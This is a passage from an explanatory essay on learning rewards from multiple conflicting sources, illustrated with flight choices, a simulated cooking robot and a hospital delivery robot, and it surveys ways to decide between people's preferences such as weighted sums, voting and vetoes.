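Multiplying bell curves passes the first two tests only because a bell curve never gives any value a probability of exactly zero.

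The flight example shows how MIRD can go wrong. If the simulated runs are split evenly between the $1 and $9 flights, they average $5 and 5 hours, although a 5-hour flight was available for $2. To explain why the runs almost never include the $2 flight, the fitted reward has to assign positive value to higher prices and longer flights. It still reproduces the even split on this menu, as the proof implies, but on a new menu with a 12-hour flight for $12, it would lead an agent to choose that flight. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that rewards which produce the right behaviour in one setting may not do so in another.

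MIRD and MIRD-IF were tested on a simulated cooking robot that can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then cake or toast. None of these steps can be undone. One source strongly favoured cake, the other strongly favoured toast, and both slightly favoured pasta. MIRD made dough, which kept cake and toast possible but ruled out pasta. MIRD-IF left the flour alone, in case both sources were wrong about their favourites. Adding the rewards made the robot go straight to cake or toast. Making dough is more useful, but keeping the flour is safer, and no method can do both.

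In another test, one source rewarded only toast and the other rewarded only cake, by a smaller amount. Adding the rewards always produced toast. MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to follow one source just because its reward was larger, though they sometimes did nothing when making dough would have been better. The experiments involved no people and did not test asking questions, which the flight example requires.

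### Separate rewards, and who decides between them

Staying uncertain makes sense if later evidence could show which reward is right. But if the ward worker really wants a slow, close robot and the others don't, both rewards are right, and waiting for more evidence won't resolve the contradiction.

Adding context may remove the conflict. If the ward worker wants the robot slow and close only during unloading, the designers can record when someone is unloading and let the weights differ at those times. This works when people want different things in different situations, but not when one person is unloading while another is in a hurry in the same corridor.

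The designers can instead give each group its own reward, as in the earlier repair with weights (1, 1) for three of the staff and (−1, 0) for the ward worker. This reveals which decisions are actually in dispute:

| Change to a run | Gain for the three staff | Gain for the ward worker |
|---|---|---|
| One unit slower, three units more clearance | 2 | 1 |
| Two units faster, same clearance | 2 | −2 |

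Everyone welcomes the first change, so the robot can make it without settling the argument. Corrente and colleagues extend this check to everything that each person's statements leave open. The strongest possible conclusion is that an option is better for every person under every reward that fits that person's statements. The weakest is that it is better for at least one person under at least one such reward. Conclusions about "at least one person" can't be chained, because one person may prefer A to B and another B to C without anyone preferring A to C.

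The second change needs a rule for deciding between people. One option is to add up everyone's rewards. Krasheninnikov and colleagues cite a 1955 theorem by John Harsanyi in support of maximising a weighted sum, which leads to outcomes where nobody can gain unless somebody else loses. But the theorem doesn't determine how much weight each person should get, and comparisons can't determine it either. The reward weights (−1, 0) and (−10, 0) both satisfy the ward worker's correction. Adding the other three people's rewards gives (2, 3) in the first case and (−7, 3) in the second, so whether the robot hurries or dawdles depends on the scale of the ward worker's reward, which nobody measured.

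Majority voting avoids the problem of scale, but it ignores how much each person cares, and majority preferences can form cycles. The hospital could also give the ward worker a veto on the ward, or let the two groups take turns. Choosing among these rules requires judging whose interests should count and by how much. A minimal conflict can show that somebody has to make that judgement, but not what it should be.

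Designers could ask people about the decision rule itself. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) models a person as having several priorities that can conflict, and lets them answer that they are torn or indifferent. In simulations, forcing a choice damaged learning badly on some measures and modestly on others, while allowing people to report conflict or indifference sped it up substantially. The paper also suggests asking people how a decision rule should work, and applying the method across people as well as within one person. Hospital staff who disagree about individual runs might then agree that clearance comes first whenever patients are in the corridor, though they might disagree about that rule too.
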